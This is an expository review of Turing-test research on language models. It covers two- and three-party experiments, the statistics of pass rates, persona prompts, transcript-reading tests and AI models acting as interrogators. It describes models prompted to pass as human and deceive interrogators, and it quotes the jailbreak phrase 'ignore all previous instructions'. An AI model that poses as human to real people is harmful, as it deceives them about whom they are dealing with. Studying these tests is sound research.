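The researchers defended the two-player format as customary, convenient and free of a third player. Those are good reasons for an experimenter, but they don't answer the complaint that the interrogator never compares the machine with a person side by side, as Turing's main version requires.

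A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. In signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of such judgements, each witness leaves an impression of humanness that varies from game to game, and interrogators answer "human" when it is strong enough. Pass rates of 67% for humans and 54% for GPT-4 imply that the average human left an impression about a third of a standard deviation stronger than GPT-4's. If interrogators compared a human with GPT-4 and chose whichever left the stronger impression, they would pick the human about 60% of the time. Real three-party games may not follow the model, partly because interrogators must divide their time between two conversations. Still, a machine that scores above 50% when judged alone can lose more often than it wins when compared directly with a person.

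The five-minute limit left little time for questions, and the delays before replies reduced it further. An interrogator who typed 60-character questions at 40 words a minute and waited at least 12 seconds for each answer could ask about ten at most. Jones and Bergen's limit matches the one in Turing's forecast, but Turing was predicting how average interrogators would do, which doesn't establish that five minutes is long enough for an adequate test.

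Jones and Bergen say that their results probably understate how easily a machine could deceive people elsewhere, because their interrogators knew they might be talking to one and their only task was to find out. This argument is convincing for a brief exchange with a stranger, but not for a friendship or working relationship conducted by text, in which people have weeks to notice something odd. The researchers later examined both format and length in three-party games of 5 and 15 minutes, which UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes.

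The pass mark is the hardest of the three to settle. Jones and Bergen had chosen chance level with strangers online in mind. GPT-4 reached it, but human witnesses scored higher, at 67%, which the researchers attributed to interrogators' rising expectations of machines.

That explains why humans fall short of 100%, but the gap between them and GPT-4 still matters. Interrogators were suspicious of both kinds of witness, yet still identified the people as human more often. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (Rathi et al., 2024), published soon afterwards by members of the same research group, describes GPT-4's 54% as indistinguishable from chance but below the human level.

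Both benchmarks are legitimate, but they answer different questions. GPT-4's 54% score shows that an interrogator's verdict of "human" on it is worth very little. The gap between that score and the human one shows how closely GPT-4 talks as people do, and it came close without matching them. For an unqualified claim about passing the Turing test, the second comparison is closer to what Turing asked, since he compared a machine's success with a human's.

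### The repeat with students

The peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in June 2025, with Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor added as authors. The pass rates from the Prolific experiment are unchanged, but the claim is more cautious. In the preprint, Jones and Bergen wrote that the results "provide the first robust empirical demonstration" that a machine had passed a two-party test. In the published abstract, they put "On some interpretations" before those words.

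They also added a second experiment, in which GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, passed 77% of the time using the same prompt as GPT-4. Human witnesses passed 71% of the time. Each of the 111 undergraduates played eight rounds, questioning four machines and two people and serving twice as a witness, so this experiment lacked the safeguard of limiting each participant to one game.

GPT-4o scored 77% and people scored 71%, so GPT-4o met both marks. If interrogators had judged equal numbers of humans and machines, they would have been right in 47% of games, slightly worse than chance. The six-point lead over humans is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4o was more convincing than a person. But GPT-4o no longer had the 13-point deficit that had made GPT-4's pass debatable.

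Part of the improvement could have come from the change of interrogators. But if students were simply more trusting, they should have trusted humans more too, and the human pass rate rose by only four points, compared with 23 for the machine. The better explanation is that GPT-4o played the part more convincingly, or that its persona of a casual young person was better suited to conversations with students than with Prolific workers, whose average age was 35. Jones and Bergen released the full transcripts of the student games, so other researchers can look for evidence of either explanation.

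Nobody can now repeat the original experiment exactly. Jones and Bergen tested two dated versions of the models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through its standard programming interface. The company never released GPT-4's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so outside laboratories have no copy to run. They can still give the old prompt to a newer model, but if the score changes, they will have to work out how much of the change comes from the model and how much from interrogators who have had two more years to get used to chatbots.

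## Randomised experiments with a human and a machine side by side

The 2024 experiment gave each interrogator a single witness. When researchers first put GPT-4 through a three-party test, it did badly. In a preprint of March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that interrogators had judged GPT-4.5, a newer OpenAI model, to be the human in nearly three games out of four. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026.

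### Why a direct comparison should be harder

With a second witness, the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person instead of relying on their own idea of how a human stranger should sound, which may be badly out of date.

The signal detection model applied to the 2024 results gives an estimate of how much comparing witnesses side by side helps. Suppose the average human leaves an impression of humanness one standard deviation stronger than the average machine's. Interrogators who judge witnesses one at a time, using the best possible threshold, will be right 69% of the time. Those who compare a human and a machine directly will be right 76% of the time. Accuracy depends on the gap between the two averages divided by 2 for single judgements, but by the square root of 2 (about 1.41) for comparisons, so the same gap produces higher accuracy in comparisons.

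Conversely, a machine that seems slightly more human than most people benefits from direct comparison, which increases the effect of that difference on the result. The three-party test is therefore harder only for a machine that seems less human than real people, as GPT-4 did in 2024.

The three-party format also makes the interrogator divide the time between two conversations. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation ran to eight messages, or about four questions to each witness. Jones and Bergen did not test the same model with the same prompt in both formats. GPT-4o passed 77% of the time in their two-party games with a persona prompt, but won only about one in five of their three-party games without one. Because the format and the prompt changed together, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of either.

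### Two early failures

Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests of language models, one by Restrepo Echavarría (2025) and one by Temtsin and colleagues (2025). In both, interrogators correctly identified the machine at least nine times out of ten.

Restrepo Echavarría ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4 with different interrogators and human witnesses, and nine of the ten interrogators told the two apart. The published probability of this result from guessing is below 1%. That is correct for exactly nine right verdicts (10 in 1,024), but a significance test normally counts nine or more, which gives 11 in 1,024, just over 1%. Either way, ChatGPT-4 almost certainly did worse than a person would have. It is uncertain how much worse, because ten games are compatible with its true win rate being anywhere from almost zero to about 45%.

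When asked what had given the machine away, the interrogators answered that it had responded more intelligently than the human.

Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, rejected the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Ten trials with a single prompt are weak evidence for it, and the statistics were poor. The interrogators also held the two conversations one after the other, so they had to compare the second witness with their memory of the first, and it was unclear how the seven-minute limit worked. Of these complaints, the single prompt looks the most serious in hindsight, because a machine that loses by seeming too clever may only need an instruction to seem less clever.

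Temtsin and colleagues, among them the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, objected that none of the studies claiming that a language model passed had followed Turing's instructions faithfully. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in a three-party game with no time limit. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, as a benchmark. All but one participant identified the machine, so GPT-4-Turbo could have matched the men only if the men had also fooled almost nobody.

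The unlimited time may partly explain such a lopsided result. But GPT-4o, a later model, lost nearly four-fifths of its five-minute games against people when Jones and Bergen gave it no persona. Interrogators could evidently identify a model of that generation in a short game too, if it was playing without a persona.

### GPT-4.5 against people

Jones and Bergen preregistered their experiment and ran it twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university (average age 21), who received course credit, and then with 158 Prolific workers (average age 39). Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator questioned a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Participants received no feedback between rounds.

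The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona prompt. ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona were the weaker comparisons. The software sorted these six machines into four groups: the two weaker ones, the two strong models without a persona, LLaMa with one, and GPT-4.5 with one. Each interrogator was to meet one machine from each group. No interrogator therefore questioned GPT-4.5 with its persona more than once, so a few gullible people couldn't inflate its score through repeated games. Interrogators could meet the same persona twice, once played by LLaMa and once by GPT-4.5, which should have made the second one easier to recognise.

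The table gives the win rates, with the number of games in brackets. The percentages come from the published counts, so GPT-4o's overall figure rounds to 22% here, although the article gives 21%.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% (254) |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% (247) |
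| LLaMa without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% (123) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 35% (141) |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% (133) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 22% (125) |

GPT-4.5 with its persona had a win rate significantly above 50% among both the students (z = 3.86) and the Prolific workers (z = 5.87). This removes the main statistical weakness of the 2024 pass, because careless guessing can't push a win rate above 50%. If guesswork explained all of ELIZA's wins, about 47% of verdicts would have been guesses, and the attentive interrogators would have judged GPT-4.5 to be the human about 93% of the time. The real share of guesses was probably much lower, because some people gave reasons for choosing ELIZA, such as that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

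LLaMa's result is less clear. It won 56% of its games overall, but 65% among the Prolific workers and 45% among the students, who may have benefited from knowing the same campus as their human witnesses. A difference that large would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand experiments. Among the students, the data are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 36% to 55%, so LLaMa may have done as well as a person or much worse.

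The article reports a p of 0.08 for the hypothesis that LLaMa fell below chance among the students, but the z printed beside it, −0.961, corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.17. The researchers seem to have halved several of these p-values by mistake, since they give 0.50 for GPT-4.5 when it should be close to 1. The error works against their own claim, because it makes LLaMa's shortfall look closer to significant than it was.

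### Fifteen minutes, and an hour

Interrogators had been able to put only about four questions to each witness, so Jones and Bergen preregistered a third experiment to see whether more time would help them identify the machines. Games lasted 15 minutes, and interrogators could not cut them short. Jones and Bergen kept 396 games from 205 Prolific workers, who each played two rounds as interrogator and two as witness. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22, enough for about eleven questions to each witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona prompt.

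Both language models passed again. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over the humans was barely significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.05), and LLaMa's was not significant.

Set beside the five-minute games with the same kind of participants, the results suggest that time did help the interrogators.

| Machine witness, Prolific workers only | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
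|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 76% (147) | 59% (150) |
| LLaMa with persona | 65% (139) | 56% (151) |
| ELIZA | 27% (73) | 17% (95) |

The first row changes both the model and the time limit, so it can't show what caused the drop. The other two rows each compare the same system at both time limits. LLaMa fell by nine points and ELIZA by about eleven. Either fall alone could be chance, but chance would produce two such falls together only about 3% of the time. The comparison is still rough, because the researchers recruited the two sets of workers separately and interrogators had fewer rounds to practise in the longer experiment.

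Data from within the five-minute experiments are harder to interpret because interrogators could stop whenever they liked. They were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. Someone who has caught an obvious machine stops early, so a long game against ELIZA may just mean that the interrogator was puzzled. In the 15-minute games, where everyone had the same time, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

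The 15-minute experiment shows that these models did not pass only because conversations were limited to five minutes. It is weaker evidence about longer tests. If LLaMa's score really fell nine points when the time tripled, another fall of the same size would put it below chance level. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that tests lasting one or several hours might be harder to pass.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe a three-party test they ran in Finnish with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in games that took between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected the model to fail because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Sixty-six people registered and 36 completed the test, in May 2026. In the final verdicts, 17 interrogators picked the human, 16 picked the machine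 and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

The median interrogator in this experiment asked only five questions in an hour, fewer than half as many as in the 15-minute games in English. Every participant was interrogator and witness at once, and each question went to both witnesses, whose answers then appeared together. Interrogators had plenty of time to think about each pair of answers but little chance to follow up a suspicion.

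Thirty-six games are also too few to show that people can't tell the difference. The result is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about two-thirds, and an experiment of this size would fail to detect an accuracy of two-thirds more than half the time. Segersven and Henttonen didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that their method could detect a poor imitation. Their result adds a second language and a newer model to the evidence, but it is much weaker evidence than the English experiments.

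### The persona in the prompt

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a persona prompt and 35% without one, so a sceptic can fairly question whether the credit for passing belongs to the model or to the people who wrote its instructions.

Even the prompt without a persona announced a Turing test and included the instruction, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also contained the instructions that human participants received, a description of the screen, recent news, and facts a real participant would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added the character of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored 33 points higher among the Prolific workers and 42 points higher among the students, while LLaMa scored 18 and 19 points higher.

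Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and the two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. The best performer in such a study usually owes its score partly to luck, so the score tends to drop on a second attempt. That selection didn't inflate the 73%, which comes from new games played after the choice, under hypotheses registered beforehand. The experiment shows that the best combinations the researchers could find will pass, but it is weak evidence about a typical model with a typical prompt.

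The researchers reply that every artificial system needs instructions from somebody. ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules a person wrote. Developers could also train the same manner into a model so that it needed no persona prompt, and the researchers think nobody would then draw a different conclusion about the machine.

This is a good answer to the charge of cheating, since Turing expected programmers to prepare their machines for the game. It is a weaker defence of treating the score as a measure of what the model understands. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with both prompts, but without the persona it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, so those abilities alone were not enough for it to pass.

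Jones and Bergen concede part of this. They think it is significant that a model that knows it is in a Turing test can't easily work out what behaviour will look human. In UC San Diego's account of the research, Bergen said the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

GPT-5.2 may have been better at working out how to play the part. Segersven and Henttonen wrote no persona for it. Instead, they gave the model the description of the experiment that participants received and asked it to write a prompt that would let a language model play the part credibly. They used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to write about as many words as the human witness had written. This helped the model because length is an easy clue, and an impostor online would not know how long a rival's answer was going to be. Even so, the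 model devised its own character, and interrogators did no better than chance. With only 36 games, this is weak evidence that the objection applies less to newer models.

Another objection is that the persona was a stylistic trick, since people don't expect lower-case slang from a chatbot. Jones and Bergen answer that superficial features can make a machine lose but can't be enough to make it win, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than at least half of the real people it is compared with.

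The direct comparison shows that interrogators found the machine more convincing than the human witness, but not what convinced them. If they decide largely by style, a machine with the right style can beat real people on style alone. Coaching the human witnesses too would be a better check. Jones and Bergen say that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but they did not test this.

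The objection hardly matters for online deception, because someone who wants a chatbot to pass as a person will write it a persona. Jones told UC San Diego that this is relatively easy.

### More human than the humans

If interrogators could not distinguish GPT-4.5 from a person, it should have won about half of its games. It won 73%, so reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have correctly identified the machine 73% of the time. The verdicts therefore contain a good deal of information about which witness was the machine. On this view, GPT-4.5 overshot the 50% target, and LLaMa, at 56%, came closer to it.

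The article's wording gives the objection some support. Jones and Bergen say they are testing the hypothesis that a model's win rate is "not significantly different from 50%". GPT-4.5 failed by that criterion, because its win rate was significantly different from 50% in both groups. But they actually tested whether the rate was significantly below 50%, and GPT-4.5 easily passed that test.

They acknowledge that a machine that does significantly better than people has, in one sense, failed a test of indistinguishability. But they point out that if both witnesses were human, one may still win far more often because of personality or a knack for written conversation, and nobody would conclude that the winner isn't human. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, because they never observe humanness directly. A machine can fit that idea better than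 most people do, just as it might write better poems than most people.

Giunti reaches the same verdict from the definition of the test and counts a win rate of 50% or more as a pass. Turing's question partly supports him, since an interrogator who is wrong more often when a machine is playing can hardly be said to have detected it.

To benefit from reversing their verdicts, the interrogators would also have had to know beforehand that the more human-seeming witness was usually the machine. They did not know this, and the experiment never told them whether their verdicts were right. With that feedback, some would probably learn the rule. It might not work for long, though, because it depends on one persona and on human witnesses who make no special effort, and either could change.

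GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, so ordinary interrogators, relying on their own judgement for five minutes, could not pick out the human. But its conversations did differ in some systematic way from those of the human witnesses, since a machine that conversed exactly as people do would have won only half the time. In the signal detection model, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the average person by almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is a large difference.

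GPT-5's 59% over 15 minutes is closer to that. But the longer games may have lowered its score by making the persona harder to keep up, and nobody has tested GPT-4.5 in 15-minute games, so the results don't show that GPT-5 is the more faithful imitation.

### Newer models and harder rivals

The PNAS article appeared in May 2026, and no letter in reply seems to have been published. No independent group has yet repeated the English experiment at close to its original size. The Finnish test comes closest, but it used a different language and prompt and had about 1/28 as many games as Jones and Bergen analysed in their five-minute experiments.

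Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Who are you?*, a different kind of follow-up that tested whether a language model could imitate a particular person to people who knew that person. In their "Personal Imitation Game", an interrogator spends up to ten minutes in a chat room with a target and an impersonator and must say which is the real target. They built their system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages, and recruited 20 of the author's friends and colleagues.

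When the system competed with the author in person, interrogators picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10. As Wellyanto and colleagues state, chance alone could easily produce either result (p = 0.26 and p = 0.34). The second comparison is the more original because the machine competes with a person who is also pretending, as in Turing's version but not in the standard test.

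The rules protected the impersonators, because players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking off-topic personal questions. A real friend with doubts would immediately ask about a shared memory. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe separate research in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from a certain person. Current imitation methods failed to fool the acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

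GPT-5.2 is the newest model with a published result in a three-party test among strangers. The models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since then appear to be untested in this format. Their scores are hard to predict from their greater capability, because GPT-4.5's score depended heavily on its prompt.

LLaMa's results will be the easiest to retest with future interrogators. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen accessed GPT-5 through the label "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can reassign to a different version. Meta published the weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B, so any laboratory with enough computing power can run the same model with the same prompt and see whether people have become harder to fool.

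## Tests without live questioning

In the live experiments, the person who gave the verdict also chose the questions. Online, people often judge who is real just by reading an exchange between strangers. Some researchers have reproduced this situation in the laboratory, others have replaced the human interrogator with a machine, and one group used no conversation at all. Comparing their results with those of the live experiments gives some idea of what live questioning adds.

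### Reading someone else's interrogation

In a displaced Turing test, people read the transcript of an earlier game and say whether the witness was a human or a machine. They benefit from the interrogator's questions, but they can't ask their own, follow up on a suspicious answer or see how long the witness took to reply.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, 109 students judged whether the witnesses in 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's public games were human. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original questioners. They judged the real humans to be human in 58% of cases, and the best GPT-4 witness to be human even more often.

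A 16-point gap suggests live questioning matters a good deal. However, the interrogators were volunteers who had sought out a Turing test website, and the readers were students, so the gap could also be due to differences between the two groups.

*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) removed this problem by drawing interrogators and readers from the same student population during the same period. The live games were the 616 in which GPT-4o had outscored the human witnesses. Fifty other students then read 50 transcripts each, giving about four verdicts per game. GPT-4o also read the transcripts, with the same instructions. The table shows how often each group was right.

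| Who gave the verdict | Human witnesses | Machine witnesses | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| Student readers | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| GPT-4o as reader | 92% | 25% | 49% |

The advantage of live questioning shrank to four points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.39). Calculating back from the published test gives a plausible range from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 13. An advantage as large as the original 16 points therefore looks unlikely among these students, but a smaller, useful one is quite possible, especially against machines, where the interrogators led by seven points.

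The readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they weren't careless. But they judged GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time when it used its casual persona with misspellings, significantly more often than they judged real people to be human. When it was told just to persuade the interrogator that it was human, it passed only 30% of the time.

Rathi and colleagues offer two explanations for the interrogators' small advantage over transcript readers. The interrogators may not have known which questions would expose a machine, or the model may have answered their questions convincingly. Either way, if choosing the questions barely helped, a pass in a five-minute game with lay interrogators may be only slightly harder to achieve than a pass with transcript readers.

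A much larger project suggests the opposite, though it offers little evidence on this question. A team from Harvard, MIT, Nanyang Technological University and elsewhere published it in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, 1,916 people and ten AI systems acted as judges in 72,191 Turing-like tests. Most of these tests used ready-made material. Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга* ("Humanity has failed the Turing test"), reports that people who read conversations recognised human contributions 66% of the time and machine contributions 47%.

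The team also built a mobile app in which an interrogator questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo live. In ten conversations, the interrogators were right every time. Guessing would produce a perfect score only once in 1,024 attempts, but ten conversations are too few to rule out a true accuracy as low as about 69%. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused to answer, which identified it as the machine, and the interrogators could also use typing speed and message length as clues. Jones and Bergen had disguised these clues with prompts and artificial delays. The team repeated the live test with Meta's Llama 3, its safety restrictions turned off, and the interrogators began to make mistakes in a run of 188 tests with 28 participants. Live questioning evidently helps a lot against a poorly disguised machine, but these results are little evidence of how much it helps against a well-disguised one.

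### AI models as interrogators

The psychologist Stuart Watt proposed the inverted Turing test in 1996. In it, a machine tries to tell humans from machines, and it passes if it makes the same judgments as people would, including the same mistakes. Watt wanted to test what he called naive psychology, the everyday ability to recognise minds in others. A machine that detected impostors much better than people would not be judging as people do.

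GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the transcripts from the 2024 displaced test. Like the students, they scored below chance overall and judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did real people. GPT-4o did little better in the 2025 repeat, with 49% accuracy. It answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts, though nearly two-thirds of the witnesses were machines. The 49% understates its ability to tell them apart, because the same error rates would have given about 58% accuracy with equal numbers of humans and machines. However, it called its own casual persona human in 95% of cases. It also failed by Watt's standard, because its verdicts agreed with people's less well than people's verdicts agreed with one another.

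Two statistical detectors did better on the 2024 transcripts, with accuracies of 62% and 69%. They use a language model to measure only how predictable the wording is. Text from language models tends to be more predictable than text from people. Even 69% accuracy would be far too low to justify accusing someone of being a bot.

None of these AI readers could ask questions. In October 2026, news sites reported on an experiment in which seven chatbots could ask questions but almost never identified another AI. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported that they identified three AI participants in 98 tests. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, reported three in 238. Both articles described *When machines judge humanness*, a paper by researchers at Paris Cité University that had just appeared in Computers in Human Behavior Reports.

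Twenty members of the research group served as human witnesses. The two counts are consistent if each of the seven chatbots questioned all 20 of them, for 140 tests, and also questioned seven AI witnesses under two sets of instructions, for the other 98. Only the tests with AI witnesses included an AI to detect, so the relevant score is three out of 98, or 3%.

The chatbots included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each could ask a hidden witness up to ten questions before giving a verdict, a probability and its reasons. On average they asked about seven, and many of the questions were about feelings, memories and behaviour. Some AI witnesses had only a brief instruction to hide what they were and sound human. The rest were also told to keep a consistent personality, give short and varied answers, and make occasional small mistakes. The chatbots caught three AI witnesses, all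 of which had only the brief instruction.

A chatbot that answered "human" every time would have caught none of the 98, so the low score might only reflect a bias toward that answer. Knowing how often the chatbots wrongly flagged real people would help settle this, but the abstract gives average ratings instead of a count. On average, the chatbots put the probability of being human at 78% for the people and 88% for the AIs. If they answered "AI" only when they put that probability below 50%, they flagged at most 44% of the people, and perhaps far fewer. But a general bias toward "human" would have raised both averages equally, and the chatbots rated the AIs significantly higher than the people.

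The tests with human witnesses lasted nearly 19 minutes on average, longer than almost any of the live games in English. Time and freedom to ask questions evidently don't help an interrogator who misreads the answers. But the result isn't direct evidence of whether the same witnesses would have fooled people. The chatbots were also more than a year old when the result made the news.

Newer models do much better when they have to choose between two witnesses. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave a range of AI systems 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute three-party games and asked which of the two witnesses was human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for GPT-4 and 40% for GPT-3.5. The interrogators who had played these games live were right only 55% of the time. Part of the improvement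 over the Paris chatbots may come from the format, since a model that must pick one witness can't call everybody human.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, performed best. It was right 89% of the time when it compared two conversations, but only 77% of the time when it classified one at a time. The signal detection model predicts a similar gain, from 77% to roughly 86%.

The persona prompts that had fooled people also made the language models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96% against witnesses without a persona to 59% against witnesses with one, and GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%. The live interrogators had dropped from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because a persona affects the impression a witness gives more than the statistical patterns in its wording. Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as more of an LLM detector than an AI detector, because it was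 only 59% accurate against ELIZA, which isn't a language model. Both language models identified ELIZA every time.

This result bears more directly on the live experiments than the others in the group. GPT-4.5 had beaten its human rivals, yet software could identify it from its messages. The interrogators saw the same messages, so a lack of good questions can't fully explain their mistakes. They also missed evidence in the answers. A machine that passes with human interrogators may therefore still be distinguishable from a human by other means.

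There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out after the models they were detecting, and may have learned from text those models wrote. The benchmark also contains essentially one persona. With speech, machines did worse than people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models classified spoken dialogues with an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for people. The best model reached 63%.

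GPTZero's success counts against Watt's proposal. The detector was more accurate than both people and language models without any understanding of minds, so accuracy at this task can't be good evidence of naive psychology. Agreement with human verdicts is not much better as a standard, because the student readers in 2025 often disagreed with each other about the same transcript.

### Behaviour without conversation

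*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, a paper from early 2024, used no interrogator. Qiaozhu Mei, Yutong Xie, Walter Yuan and the Stanford economist Matthew Jackson gave ChatGPT a standard personality questionnaire and a set of games that economists use to measure traits such as generosity, trust and willingness to take risks. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. The researchers compared the chatbot's answers with those of more than 100,000 people from over 50 countries.

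Mei and colleagues replaced the interrogator with a calculation. It compares one answer from the chatbot with one from a randomly chosen person, and treats whichever is more common among people as more likely to be the human's. The chatbot passes if it does at least as well in these comparisons as another random person would. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random human. Where it differed from the average person, it tended to be more generous and cooperative.

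This pass mark favours typical answers. Suppose that 60% of people split the money evenly in the dictator game and 40% keep it all. A machine that always splits it evenly will tie with 60 people out of every 100 and beat the other 40. It never loses, so it seems more human than a randomly chosen person, who would lose to another 24 times out of 100. But a hundred copies of the machine would differ from a hundred people, because none of the copies would keep the money. The comparison can show that single answers fall well within the human range, but not that the machine's answers vary as people's do.

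In the Science article that criticised the GPT-4 experiment, Mitchell remarked that Turing might not have recognised this set of games as his test. Nobody converses with the machine, and the machine isn't trying to pass as human. Because the games are fixed, nobody can surprise it or ask a follow-up question either.

The result is still useful for judging whether a chatbot would bargain or share roughly as people do, but it has almost no bearing on the live experiments. GPT-4 could give ordinary answers in every game and then, without a suitable prompt, tell the first interrogator who asked that it was an AI. Conversely, a person who kept all the money would do badly in the dictator game, but an interrogator would easily recognise them as human.

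The Nature Human Behaviour project also included tasks without conversation, but used human judges. In one, people watched dots move across a picture and judged whether the dots traced a real person's gaze or an algorithm's imitation. Antipov reports that people identified only 50% of the imitations, while simple trained classifiers correctly identified 80% of them and 79% of the real recordings. Few people know what a record of human eye movements looks like, so their failure to spot an imitation is weak evidence that the imitation is good.

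## What interrogators asked and whether expertise helps

The interrogators in the three-party games missed evidence that software later found in the transcripts. In each study, Jones and Bergen sorted the interrogators' questions and stated reasons into categories. They also asked participants about their age, education and familiarity with language models. The results give some idea of where interrogators went wrong and whether better-informed ones did better.

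### Mostly small talk

Turing imagined an interrogator asking for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. In all three studies below, the most common approach was small talk about the witness's day, home or job.

| | 2023 public test | 2024 experiment | Three-party test, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with small talk | 27% | 36% | 61% |
| Games with knowledge or reasoning questions | 23% | 13% | 12% |
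| Stated reasons that concern linguistic style | 35% | 43% | 27% |
| Who sorted the games | People | People | GPT-4o |

The rise in small talk from 36% to 61% probably reflects a change of method. Questions about opinions, feelings and humour also rose, from 25% to 50%. Each three-party game contained two conversations, so any given topic had twice as many chances to come up. Jones and Bergen (2025) also had GPT-4o, rather than people, label the games. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* explains that GPT-4o had agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. That is a modest standard, since the two people who both labelled 100 of the games in 2024 agreed on about two-thirds of the labels for strategies and only half of those for reasons.

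Knowledge and reasoning questions stayed rare even though every other category became more common, so interrogators probably did ask few of them. This favored the machines, whose prompts had prepared them well for small talk.

### Which questions went with right answers

In the 2024 experiment, interrogators gave the right verdict in 60% of games. Jones and Bergen found higher accuracy in games where the interrogator asked about logic or maths (78%), asked about human experiences (75%) or accused the witness of being an AI (80%). In the three-party games, interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. A typical jailbreak was "ignore all previous instructions". They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences.

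Questions about human experiences had therefore gone from among the best to among the worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models answer them easily because their training text is full of people describing love or the wind on their faces. But GPT-4 was trained on plenty of such text too. The mix of witnesses may be a better explanation. Because three-quarters of the witnesses in 2024 were machines, any question that made interrogators more suspicious would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them tell people from machines. That could account for all of the 75% and most of the 78% and 80%. Suspicion alone can't help in a three-party game, because exactly one witness is human.

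The figure for logic and maths also comes from few games. Knowledge and reasoning questions of all kinds appeared in about 52 of the 402 games. Even if all 52 had involved logic or maths, the true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 65% to 87%.

Nobody assigned the questions at random, either. Interrogators who had already made up their minds were the most likely to accuse a witness, so the right verdict may have led to the accusation rather than the reverse. The witness's replies also influence what the interrogator says next, since an odd reply from ELIZA invites an odd remark in return. And people who think of trying a jailbreak may be sharper interrogators regardless of the technique they use. Jailbreaks could plausibly work, because developers train models to follow instructions and a new instruction might override the persona. But Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their data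 can't separate the effect of a technique from the effect of the person using it, and they propose telling interrogators which techniques to use. If the experimenters assigned those instructions at random, a difference in accuracy would be good evidence that the technique works.

### Style, slang and rudeness

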